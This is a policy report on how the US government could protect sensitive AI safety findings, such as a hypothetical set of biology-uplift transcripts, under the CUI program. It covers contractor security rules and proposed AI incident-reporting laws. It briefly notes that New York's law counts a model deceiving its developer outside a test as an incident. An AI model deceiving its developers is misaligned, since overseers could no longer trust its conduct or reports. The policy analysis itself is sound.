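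The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) cannot fine agencies or discipline their staff. ISOO says its powers over classified information go a little further, because it can require an agency to declassify something. It lists no similar power to order the removal of a CUI marking, though the regulation allows it to resolve disputes about the program.

ISOO's 2024 report names the four non-compliant agencies but mentions no sanctions or other consequences for missing the deadlines. The Interior Department set a target of September 2031 for physical safeguards, almost ten years after the deadline, and ISOO published the date without comment. Publicity seems to be the main penalty, and it is a weak one when half the government is in the same position.

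Staffing limits ISOO's work too. The same office oversees classified information, supports two other bodies that deal with declassification, and runs committees on industrial security and on sharing secrets with state governments. In early 2024 it had only an acting director. The agencies it supervises can also be short of staff. At one of the five that ISOO inspected in 2024, a single small team with high turnover handled classified information, industrial security, physical security and CUI.

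### The September 2026 notices

On 2 September 2026, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, signed two notices meant to restart the program. The first, Notice 2026-07, withdrew the 2020 deadlines and a 2022 notice about the White House review. In the 2022 notice, ISOO had told agencies to keep protecting sensitive information during the review, but some had treated the review as a reason to wait.

According to ISOO, each agency must appoint a senior official with the authority and resources to run its program, and a manager with direct access to that official. The agency must train everyone who handles CUI, give them regular refresher courses, and record who has completed them. It must also inspect its own program at least once a year, which addresses one of the gaps the auditors found. On 4 November, ISOO followed up with a procedure for agencies to notify it when they appoint or replace these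 officials.

The notice also requires agencies to report each year on misuse, challenges to markings and other measures of how the program is working. If ISOO publishes these reports, outsiders could see for the first time how often agencies mishandle CUI. But ISOO did not set new deadlines to replace the old ones, and the notice contains no penalty for agencies that ignore it.

Sub-agencies may write their own CUI policies with the approval of their parent department's senior official. CAISI's parent institute could therefore adopt rules for AI test results, such as a standard way to separate a publishable warning from dangerous transcripts. These rules would still have to use the CUI program's existing categories and dissemination controls.

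The second notice, 2026-08, deals with waivers. It replaces five older documents, including a memo from March 2020 that applied emergency waivers to employees working from home during the pandemic. That memo had stayed in force for more than six years. ISOO (2026) allows three types of waiver:

- An agency can waive some or all markings on CUI that it keeps to itself, if marking would be excessively burdensome.
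- It can leave old markings on a large store of existing documents, again only while it keeps them.
- In an emergency it can temporarily waive other CUI requirements, and this waiver can continue to apply when it shares the information.

Suppose CAISI had collected hundreds of thousands of pages of transcripts from several developers. The Commerce Department's senior CUI official could waive the markings as too burdensome, but would have to record how CAISI would protect the pages instead. CAISI would still have to mark any transcript before sending it to a state laboratory. A CAISI analyst who quoted an old document in a new report would have to replace the old marking with the current one.

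ISOO says emergency waivers should be extremely rare, and burden alone does not justify one. Its examples of qualifying circumstances include pandemics, fires, major system failures and a critical need to share information immediately. The last could cover an urgent warning that someone was using a released model to plan an attack.

Agencies must now send each waiver to ISOO within 30 days of the circumstances that made it necessary. If ISOO objects, the agency will have 60 days to amend or withdraw the waiver. ISOO will also keep a public collection of waivers on its website. A developer could check the collection before volunteering a finding, to see whether Commerce was storing material like the developer's transcripts without markings. ISOO (2026) presents the notice as clarifying existing rules, but reviewing waivers and making them public gives ISOO more practical oversight than it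 had under the 2020 deadlines.

### Missing markings, needless markings and leaks

Agencies can err by leaving CUI unmarked, marking information that does not qualify, or letting CUI leak. ISOO's completion figures do not distinguish among these errors, and each would damage the three parts of the biological finding differently.

A missing marking would be most dangerous on the transcripts, less dangerous on the table of results, and almost harmless on the warning. If CAISI emailed the transcripts to a state laboratory without a banner, the laboratory's staff might store them on a shared drive or forward them to a colleague because nobody had told them the transcripts were CUI. An agency with no finished policy or training is more likely to omit a banner, and also more likely to overlook one that another agency has applied.

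Needless marking would do the most harm to the warning. An official who is unsure whether a document qualifies can feel safe by marking it. If CAISI put a "FED ONLY" banner on the one-page warning, rival developers and most health departments would not receive it, and they could not challenge a marking on a document they had never seen. ISOO concedes that the program has not yet ended all the inconsistent marking and overly strict limits on sharing that it was meant to fix.

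Training people to mark more documents could make unnecessary marking more common. If an agency disciplined employees for leaving off banners but never for adding unnecessary ones, they would probably add many that weren't needed. The September notices ask agencies to report challenges to markings, but an unnecessary marking appears in those reports only if someone notices it and objects.

Information can leak even if every marking is correct. Two examples are the 2024 intrusion into the chemical security system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and a 2025 incident at the same agency. In January 2026 Politico reported, citing unnamed officials, that Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. None was classified, but some were marked "For Official Use Only". The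 uploads triggered automatic security alerts, and the Department of Homeland Security began an internal review, whose outcome was unclear when the story appeared. CISA said that Gottumukkala had permission to use the chatbot and that his use was short-term and limited.

According to that account, the department's software detected the uploads, but the markings did not stop him. CUI was also supposed to replace the label on the documents, and the department had reported its CUI policy complete by September 2024. The old label does not prove the department was breaking the rules, since an agency can waive the re-marking of old documents that it keeps. But a legacy waiver would not have allowed the department to send the documents outside without re-marking them.

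ISOO (2026) linked its March guidance on using AI with CUI to presidential instructions to make more use of AI, and did not present it as a response to the incident. The danger is greater for AI findings than for contracting papers because the people evaluating a model are likely to use other models in their work. An analyst who pasted the biology transcripts into a public chatbot for a summary would be sending an outside company possible instructions for a dangerous agent, and CAISI might not be able to get them deleted.

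Better training would reduce all three kinds of failure, but the other remedies can conflict. Marking more documents leaves fewer unmarked but increases the number marked needlessly. Sending the transcripts to fewer people makes a leak less likely, but fewer experts can then spot a mistake in CAISI's analysis.

### Whether the program is unfinished or unsound

ISOO argues that the program has not yet been fairly tested. The pandemic interrupted it, and then the White House spent two years considering whether to replace it. The purchasing rule that would apply CUI standards consistently to contractors was still a draft in the summer of 2026. ISOO blamed the delay for gaps in security and for agencies taking their own approaches.

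In a talk described by ClearanceJobs, Thomas also argued that CUI's consistent markings, tied to security standards, are better than the labels they replaced, which he said were "just vibes". A recipient who sees "CUI" can look up what to do, whereas "Official Use Only" could mean something different at each agency. He also considers CUI ideal for testing automation and AI that agencies could later use with classified information, because CUI is unclassified. A mistake in such a test would probably do little harm with most CUI, but one involving the transcripts could be very serious.

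The record on classified information partly supports this defence. Agencies have had more than seventy years to learn the classification system, yet a third of the documents ISOO sampled in 2024 had errors. Eight of the nine classification guides it reviewed that year were deficient in some way. Only one of the agencies whose training it reviewed was actively removing people from classified systems when they missed their training. An imperfect record does not by itself show that a system is badly designed, and anyone who would classify the transcripts to avoid CUI's errors should expect errors in classification too.

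The defence is less convincing on oversight. Even if every agency finished its policy, the public would still depend on agencies' reports about themselves, collected by an office that cannot punish them. Agencies have also had since 2010 to prepare, yet some of the target dates they gave ISOO are in 2029 or later. With more staff, but no new powers, ISOO could fix part of this by sampling CUI documents as it already samples classified ones and publishing the error rates.

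Without waiting for all 82 agencies, a developer could ask to see the Commerce Department's CUI policy, the results of its latest self-inspection and proof that the people who would read the transcripts had completed their training before it sends CAISI anything. The CUI rule does not oblige CAISI to give these to a company, but the September notice requires the department to have them, and a developer volunteering its finding can withhold it until it gets an answer.

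## How defence contractors have protected CUI

In January and February 2018, hackers took 614 gigabytes of material from the unclassified network of a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, which develops submarine technology and underwater weapons. According to HeraldNet's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, the files included material on a closely held project called Sea Dragon, signals and sensor data, information about cryptographic systems in submarine radio rooms, and a Navy library on electronic warfare. Sea Dragon was a plan for a new submarine-launched anti-ship missile, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018) named China's Ministry of State Security as the suspected thief.

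CAISI would run a similar risk if it sent the developer its report on the biology transcripts, because the report would then be on a private network. Defence contractors have kept CUI on such networks for years, under stricter contract terms than most civilian contractors face. Their record is therefore the best evidence of how well companies protect CUI.

### How unclassified files can reveal a secret

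*Chinese Hackers Steal Trove of U.S. Navy Sub Data* (The Maritime Executive, 2018) reports that none of the stolen files was classified, but officials said the material could be considered classified when viewed as a whole. Security officials call this problem aggregation. For example, a parts order might show a missile's diameter, a schedule which submarine will test it, and a sensor log how far it flew. Each document reveals little alone, but someone with all three could estimate what the weapon can do.

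Obama's classification order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard for classification. But someone has to notice the combination first. A contractor that collects unclassified files over several years can assemble a combination that meets the standard without anyone deciding that the contractor should hold such information.

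AI hazard findings would become more sensitive when combined, in the same way. If CAISI held tables of results from five developers, a reader could pick the most useful model for each stage of the exercise and get further than with any single model. CAISI could classify its comparison of the five models and keep its report on each model as CUI, so each developer's uncleared staff could still read about their own model.

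### The defence contract clause

After the 2018 theft, Navy spokespersons pointed to the rule requiring companies to tell the government about cyber incidents affecting networks that contain CUI. ClearanceJobs' *China Steals U.S. Submarine Information* (2018) noted that the attack had been discovered too late to stop it.

A standard defence contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to meet Revision 2 of the NIST standard SP 800-171, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the same duties on to their subcontractors, according to NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*. Contractors that store controlled defence information with a cloud company must also make sure that the company's security is good enough.

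Another clause requires contractors to score their own compliance and enter the result in a Defense Department database. A contractor starts with the maximum of 110 points and loses one, three or five points for each of the standard's 110 requirements it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters. A company that met none of them would score −203.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 in January 2021, which meant it could have been missing at most six requirements. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, or 252 points below the maximum, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

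MORSECORP had implemented just 22% of the 110 requirements, or about 24, when a consultant assessed it, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP Over Cybersecurity Program*. It lost an average of nearly three points for each of the other 86 or so. The company had reported a score 246 points higher than the consultant's. Any decline in its security during the eighteen months between the two scores is unlikely to explain a gap of roughly 80 requirements. MORSECORP left the old score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

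### The move to outside assessors

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' claims about their own cybersecurity. It introduced the program in 2020 with five levels and cut them to three in 2021. Contractors must reach the level a contract specifies before they can win it.

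| Level | Information covered | Requirements | Assessment under the original plan | Assessment during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | By the contractor, every year | Same |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 Revision 2 | Every three years, usually by an outside assessor | By the contractor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that the most capable attackers are likely to want | More than 130 | By government assessors, every three years | Not required |

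The department expected about 37% of defence contractors to need Level 2. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), 35% of all contractors would need an outside assessment and only 2% could assess themselves. Contractors handling CUI in the Registry's defence group had to have an outside assessment. Proprietary business information belongs to a different group, so a contractor whose only CUI was something like the biology transcripts might not have needed one even under the original plan.

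Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. The department would have started requiring outside assessments for Level 2 a year later, in Phase 2. Level 3 requirements would have followed in 2027 and full use of the program in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026).

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and all later phases, citing the cost to small suppliers. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026) reported Small Business Administration estimates that compliance costs about $593,800 for a company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the higher figure comes from meeting the standard, which contractors must still do. Suspending the outside assessments would then save only the remaining third.

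There were also too few assessors. The Small Business Administration counted about 100 for more than 120,000 small contractors. If each contractor had needed an assessment every three years, each assessor would have had to complete more than one a day.

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the program. By 9 September it had more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Under a 3 September memo, contracting officers already had to remove outside assessments from their requirements. In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November. The Department of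 War describes the program as "paused in Phase 1" and gives no date for restarting it.

Some contractors are continuing with certification despite the pause. In a survey by Redspin, a company that assesses contractors, 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had Level 2 certification from an outside assessor, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Large contractors can also still require certification from their suppliers, and only 23.3% of them said they were relaxing that requirement.

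At the November hearing, witnesses complained more about markings than about the security standard. Lyndon Lattie's five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an assessment. He said the department's task force had found that clearer CUI marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing such costs. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company, said suppliers often could not separate the sensitive information in an engineering drawing from the details they needed to make the part, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The biological finding is easier to divide, because the developer wrote the warning, the table and the transcripts as separate documents.

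### Suing contractors for fraud

The government can also use the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money may owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A contractor that requests payment while knowing it has broken the security terms of its contract may be making such a claim. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, so employees who know about weak security have a strong reason to report it.

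MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle its case in 2025, and the whistleblower received $851,000. The settlement did not indicate that anyone had stolen CUI, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* (2025).

On 3 November 2026, ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million, the largest cybersecurity settlement under the Act so far. Consultants had told the companies in 2018, and again in 2024, that their systems lacked dozens of required controls. The government calculated that these findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21. It also alleged that the companies had kept controlled defence information with a cloud provider without checking its security. The companies did not admit liability, and the government did not allege a breach, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches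 $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The companies' former director of cybersecurity, who brought the lawsuit, will receive $2.35 million.

Research institutions can be liable too. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which contracts with government for work done at Georgia Tech, paid $875,000 over Air Force and Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency contracts, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. Camejo (2026), in *CMMC is (Not) Cancelled*, wrote that the allegations included submitting a score for a "fictitious" computer environment that held none of the CUI. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by securing one system for CAISI's report but letting engineers discuss the report on an unsecured one.

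In June 2026, LOGZONE, an Alabama company, agreed to pay $507,144 in a settlement over two Navy contracts. Government assessors had scored the company at −170, according to Camejo, a security consultant. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) describes the case as a sign that the government was looking more closely at self-assessments.

### Rules for civilian contractors

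Most civilian agencies have had no equivalent of the defence clause. In January 2025 the Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA proposed adding one to the government-wide purchasing rules (Federal Register, 2025). They revised the proposal on 23 June 2026 and took comments for a month. The rule was close to completion in early October.

The revision gives contractors 72 hours to report a suspected or confirmed CUI incident, up from eight in the first version. They would have to keep information about the incident for at least 90 days and, except under defence contracts, report it through a website run by CISA. The revision also leaves out key provisions on contractors' financial liability, according to National Law Review's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* (2026).

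Contractors to civilian agencies would have to meet Revision 3 of SP 800-171, while defence contractors still follow Revision 2. An AI developer that sold its models to both the Army and the Department of Energy might have to meet both revisions or keep the two sets of CUI on separate systems.

Under the proposal, a developer bidding for a government contract could not use information from the government for its own purposes, whether or not it was marked as CUI, unless the information was public or had lawfully come from someone else. So the developer generally could not train a model on documents an agency had sent it. It would also have to identify information of its own that it gave the government, such as proprietary business information, according to Mondaq's *Last Call* (2026). If the finding arose under the contract, the developer could identify the table and the transcripts as trade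 secrets when doing so.

On 5 January 2026, without waiting for the purchasing rule, GSA issued a guide for contractors that keep CUI on their own systems. A contractor must define which systems will hold the CUI, document their security, pay for an independent assessment, get GSA's approval, and then send in evidence, such as vulnerability scans, every quarter. According to National Law Review (2026), GSA will not punish a contractor for having an incident but will escalate if the contractor fails to report it.

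GSA therefore asks for the independent assessment that the Defense Department has suspended. It also approves each system before the contractor can use it for CUI, whereas a false score in the defence database may go unnoticed for years. But GSA's process covers only systems at moderate confidentiality, which seems too low for the biology transcripts.

### Whether enforcement is still weak

Contractors face much stronger enforcement than federal agencies do. An agency that misses a CUI deadline appears in ISOO's annual report, but a contractor that lies about its security can lose millions of dollars.

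Enforcement is slow, though. ILC's alleged violations began in January 2018, and the settlement came almost nine years later. If a foreign government had copied a set of biology transcripts in the first year, the payment would not have recovered them. The 72-hour reporting rule works faster, but only once the contractor has noticed the theft.

The sums may also be too small to deter some companies. LOGZONE's settlement fell between the Small Business Administration's two estimates of what compliance costs. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company that allegedly failed to protect drawings of parts for defence contractors, paid $421,234, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. A small supplier that cared only about money might ignore the standard, because it would probably not get caught and would pay little more than the cost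 of compliance if it did. It would have more reason to comply if it also expected to lose its contracts, or if compliance costs less than the government estimates, as Lattie's quote suggests.

The False Claims Act also targets dishonesty more than poor security. A contractor that truthfully reported a score of −142 would be in a much better legal position than MORSECORP, even though its files would be just as exposed. The scoring method has no universal pass mark. CMMC was supposed to fill this gap by making compliance a condition of winning the contract, and contractors with unmet requirements at Level 2 still have to fix them within 180 days. But with the audits suspended, the department mostly has to rely on contractors' own word that they have done so.

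The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC assessors and so has an obvious interest in outside assessments, told the department that self-assessment had already failed. Settlements are not a measure of how many contractors misreport their scores, because the government brings cases only where it suspects a problem. But the known errors are very large, and an honest misreading of a few requirements would not account for a gap of 246 points. Enforcement will remain too weak for something as dangerous as the transcripts until the department brings back audits or greatly increases its own inspections.

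### A developer without a contract

All of these duties come from contracts. The defence clause, CMMC levels and self-assessment scores apply to companies doing defence work. The proposed purchasing rule would apply only where an agency expects a contract to involve CUI, and GSA's guide is for GSA's own contractors. A developer that volunteers its biological finding to CAISI has none of these duties for that finding.

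The False Claims Act would also be hard to use, because the developer isn't asking to be paid. Suppose the developer told CAISI that its servers met every requirement of SP 800-171, received CAISI's report and then lost it to hackers because most of the controls were missing. The government could accuse the developer of breaking its agreement, but could not point to a false claim for payment. A whistleblower on the developer's security team could not expect a share of a settlement. A deliberate lie to a federal agency can be a crime, but prosecutors would have to prove that the developer knew its statement was false.

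CAISI could write some of the missing duties into its agreement with the developer before sharing the report. It could ask for an independent assessment like GSA's, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a right to inspect the system that held the report. If the developer refused, CAISI could keep the report and brief the developer's engineers in person. Ending the sharing after a breach would also hurt the government if it still needed the developer's help.

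These terms would protect the developer's original transcripts only if the developer agreed to include them. It might agree, since it already wants to keep them from thieves and competitors. But CAISI would be asking a volunteer to apply a costly security standard to its own files, and some developers would volunteer less as a result.

### Whether the standard can stop a foreign government

NIST SP 800-171 protects CUI only at the moderate level, and NIST did not design it to stop a foreign intelligence service on its own. For CUI that skilled and well-funded attackers are likely to pursue, NIST wrote a supplement, SP 800-172. It assumes that some attackers will get in and aims to limit what they can do once inside. Its measures include actively searching for intruders and requiring two people to approve critical operations.

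CMMC Level 3 draws its extra requirements from the SP 800-172 supplement. The department had planned to introduce Level 3 in November 2027, but it has suspended that phase too, so new defence contracts currently cannot require certification at the level meant to protect against state attackers. The proposed purchasing rule would let an agency select SP 800-172 safeguards on the form that lists a contract's CUI, according to *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

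The ordinary standard, SP 800-171, can still help against a foreign government, because state hackers, like criminals, often use stolen passwords and exploit outdated software. The 2018 theft does not show whether following the standard would have been enough. The Defense Department had given contractors until the end of 2017 to implement it, and the first break-in came within weeks of that deadline, but officials never named the company or said publicly whether it had complied.

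A checklist is less useful against flaws nobody knows about yet, such as the one an attacker used to reach CISA's chemical security records in 2024. AI models that can find thousands of such flaws make this problem worse. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, mentioned advanced AI threats in September when she argued that CMMC should depend less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media.

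The transcripts would also be easier to steal than the Sea Dragon files. A company might notice 614 gigabytes leaving its network, but a full set of text transcripts could fit in an email attachment. And if CAISI's report were too well protected, a state attacker could look for the developer's originals, which might be on a less secure system.

CAISI should therefore ask for the SP 800-172 safeguards on any outside system that holds the transcripts or long quotations from them. The table of results could reasonably stay at the ordinary standard. Two witnesses at the November hearing proposed a secure online workspace where suppliers could use sensitive files without storing them on their own systems. CAISI could also adapt this idea for the transcripts. The developer's engineers and a university virologist could read them there, and CAISI would have one system to defend instead of several.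 That system would be an attractive target, though, like CISA's collection of chemical security records.

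## Proposals for reporting AI dangers to government in confidence

The contract rules for CUI do not apply to a developer that voluntarily reports a finding. Since 2024, researchers and lawmakers have proposed reporting rules for AI developers, and California and New York have passed some. These rules mostly specify who must report and how quickly. Few restrict who may read a report, and none of the main ones clearly penalizes a reader who leaks it.

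### The 2024 proposals

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share different information with different recipients. Only the government would learn how a developer had built its model and where customers were using it. Information about the model's risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers. A developer could receive this information from others only if it shared its own, which would give companies a reason to join.

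This division protects commercial secrets better than dangerous information. In their biosecurity examples, Kolt and colleagues reserve tests of a model's general skill in biology for the government. But rival developers and outside experts would receive results showing how much a model adds to existing ways of making a dangerous agent, and the documentation for these results includes the underlying data. For the invented finding, rivals could therefore get the table and perhaps the transcripts, while only the government would see a fairly harmless test of laboratory knowledge.

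The proposal partly accounts for this danger. Developers could send findings about dangerous capabilities to only some agencies, and outside experts would need very good information security. Kolt and colleagues also suggest legal sanctions for developers who misreport, but none for recipients who leak.

The same year, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that a central coordinator collect evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass it to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. The proposal resembles the way security researchers report software flaws privately so that the vendor can fix them first. The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse now does something similar for software flaws, but the government has announced no equivalent for biology.

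When these papers came out, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to give the government their safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and federal testing has since depended on voluntary agreements.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed a narrower system for the most extreme threats. An agency would investigate the root cause of an incident and could then order every relevant developer to improve its security. This would suit the biology transcripts because rival developers could learn what to fix from the order without reading the original report.

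Nobody appears to have published a proposal that names CUI as a way to protect AI findings. Someone may have suggested it in a consultation response or an internal memo, but the idea has no well-known advocate. Kolt and colleagues, for example, want agencies to be able to protect the information they receive, but do not say which legal regime should cover the agencies' copies.

### California and New York

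California's Senate Bill 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers can also use a confidential channel to send it summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally.

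The reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts incident reports and reports about internal use from the California Public Records Act. The office must limit access to reports about internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". That limit does not cover reports of incidents involving a model the public is using. The office or the state attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security.

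A report that California sent to CAISI would lose much of this protection. State law cannot exempt a federal agency's records from FOIA, so CAISI would need a federal exemption to withhold its copy and federal authority to mark it as CUI.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Reports under the act go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, exempts these reports from the state's public records law, even after the office passes them to another government body. The act says the office "may" consider the risks before sharing a report, while California's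 law requires its office to consider them.

In New York, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The Act does not penalize officials who leak reports, and neither does California's reporting section, though other state laws or an employer's disciplinary rules might apply in both states.

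Neither state would require the developer to report the hypothetical finding as an incident, because the biology exercise was a planned test and nobody was hurt. New York's definition covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer outside a test. California's is much the same.

The finding would come under New York's publication rules instead. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. It may leave out details to protect public safety or national security if it explains the omission as far as it safely can and keeps the full version for five years. The developer would probably publish something like the one-page warning and withhold the transcripts. This is close to the ideal treatment, but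 no agency would automatically get the withheld part or check whether the developer had cut too much.

### Bills in Congress

By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The table compares the two state laws with four federal proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who receives reports | What developers or evaluators must report | Would it cover the biological finding? |
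|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, but the developer must publish a summary |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department, which tells congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious cases within 48 hours | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, within 7 days | Probably |
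| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI, and any state attorney general who opts in | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Depends on how Congress defines an incident |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | Major safety incidents; outside evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Only if an evaluator judged the risk imminent |
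| American AI Security Act | NSA | Safety tests and other information before release, with access to the model | Yes |

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act fits the finding best, because it would require developers to report a dangerous capability before anyone had been harmed. The Commerce Department would decide which models were covered and set the reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). If the department required reports only for proven help with a complete weapon, the developer's written planning exercise might not qualify.

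The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the NSA review models for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber dangers. Reviews would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The bill's sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

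A report under the Great American AI Act could have many readers, because state attorneys general could opt to receive incident reports and the reports of the outside auditors whom large developers would have to hire. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists protections for whistleblowers and fines of up to $1 million a day, but no FOIA exemption for the reports and no penalty for leaking them. Published accounts of the other three federal proposals do not mention such provisions either. Short summaries can leave out confidentiality clauses, but their absence suggests that sponsors have thought more about obtaining reports than about protecting them.

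Congress may return to the subject soon. Democrats will control both chambers in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand reporting of safety incidents. Confidentiality rules would fit naturally in that bill.

### RAND's models for securing developers

A reporting law could fully protect the government's copy of the transcripts but still leave the originals on a badly secured server. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared ways to make developers improve their own security. They examined seven existing American regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, and interviewed experts from government and industry.

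| Approach | Who would run it | Which developers it would cover | Level of security | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new Commerce Department institute, under a new law | All developers of high-risk models | High, designed to resist foreign governments | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | General Services Administration, under White House budget office policy | Those that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
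| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Those that join | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | No single body | Those that cooperate | Low | Light |

Only the first approach would reliably cover the developer's original transcripts. It would include inspections and government attempts to break into the developer's systems, which go well beyond the self-assessments most defence contractors now rely on. The second approach resembles the checks GSA already makes on contractors holding CUI, and a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government.

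Mitch and colleagues recommend no single option, but advise basing the choice on how dangerous AI is likely to become and how far market pressure can be trusted to secure it. They say the prospect of catastrophic harm may justify strict government rules. If the biology transcripts could help someone start an epidemic, that is an argument for the first approach, but Congress would have to create it. Even the weakest option could help in the meantime, because it includes giving developers more access to government programs for vetting staff, which could partly make up for the lack of background checks under CUI.

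### Existing categories and a nondisclosure agreement

The government could protect AI hazard findings in three ways, but only the first needs no new law. Under that approach, CAISI would sign a nondisclosure agreement with the developer and hold its copies of the table and transcripts as proprietary business information.

The agreement could bind both sides. CAISI would promise confidentiality before it received anything, which would strengthen a later claim to Exemption 4. The developer would promise to protect CAISI's analysis and, if it were willing, its own originals to the same standard. The promise about the originals would be enforceable only under contract law, since they are not CUI. The two sides could reach an agreement in days or weeks, soon enough to matter for a model awaiting release.

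This would work for the developer's transcripts as long as they stayed commercially confidential, but not for dangers that CAISI found in a freely available model. It would also do little to contain a leak. CAISI could sue a virologist who broke the agreement, but not a stranger the virologist had sent the transcripts to.

### Extending PCII to AI

Congress could instead add AI hazard findings to the kinds of information that companies can submit as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). A developer's transcripts would then be protected from records requests, use in lawsuits or by regulators, and leaks by federal employees. The PCII program already has an office, forms and trained users, so the government would not have to build a new system.

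PCII, however, was designed for information such as a power company's security plan, which is useful to the company and a few officials. Interpreting the biology transcripts requires outside scientists, so Congress would have to loosen PCII's access rules for AI, or CAISI would have to hire every expert it wanted to consult.

PCII also protects only what companies volunteer. If Congress passed a bill like Moran's, the developer would have a legal duty to report the finding, and its report would probably no longer qualify. Congress could write an exception, but companies would then get protection from lawsuits and regulators for doing what the law already required. Like the first route, an extended PCII would not cover what CAISI discovered on its own.

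The limit on regulators would cause the most difficulty. It would reassure a developer that remembered how the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. But if the developer refused consent, officials who already had proof of the danger might spend weeks gathering that proof again while the model was on sale.

### A new category created by statute

The third route is a law that makes AI hazard findings a CUI Specified category, with its own rules on access and penalties. Congress could take much of it from the nuclear, chemical and PCII statutes. It would need to contain:

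- **A test based on danger.** An official would ask whether release would make a mass-casualty attack or a severe cyberattack significantly more likely, compared with what the public can already find. Commercial value would be irrelevant.
- **Coverage of the government's own results.** CAISI's tests of public models would qualify on the same terms as a developer's report, whether the developer had volunteered it or not.
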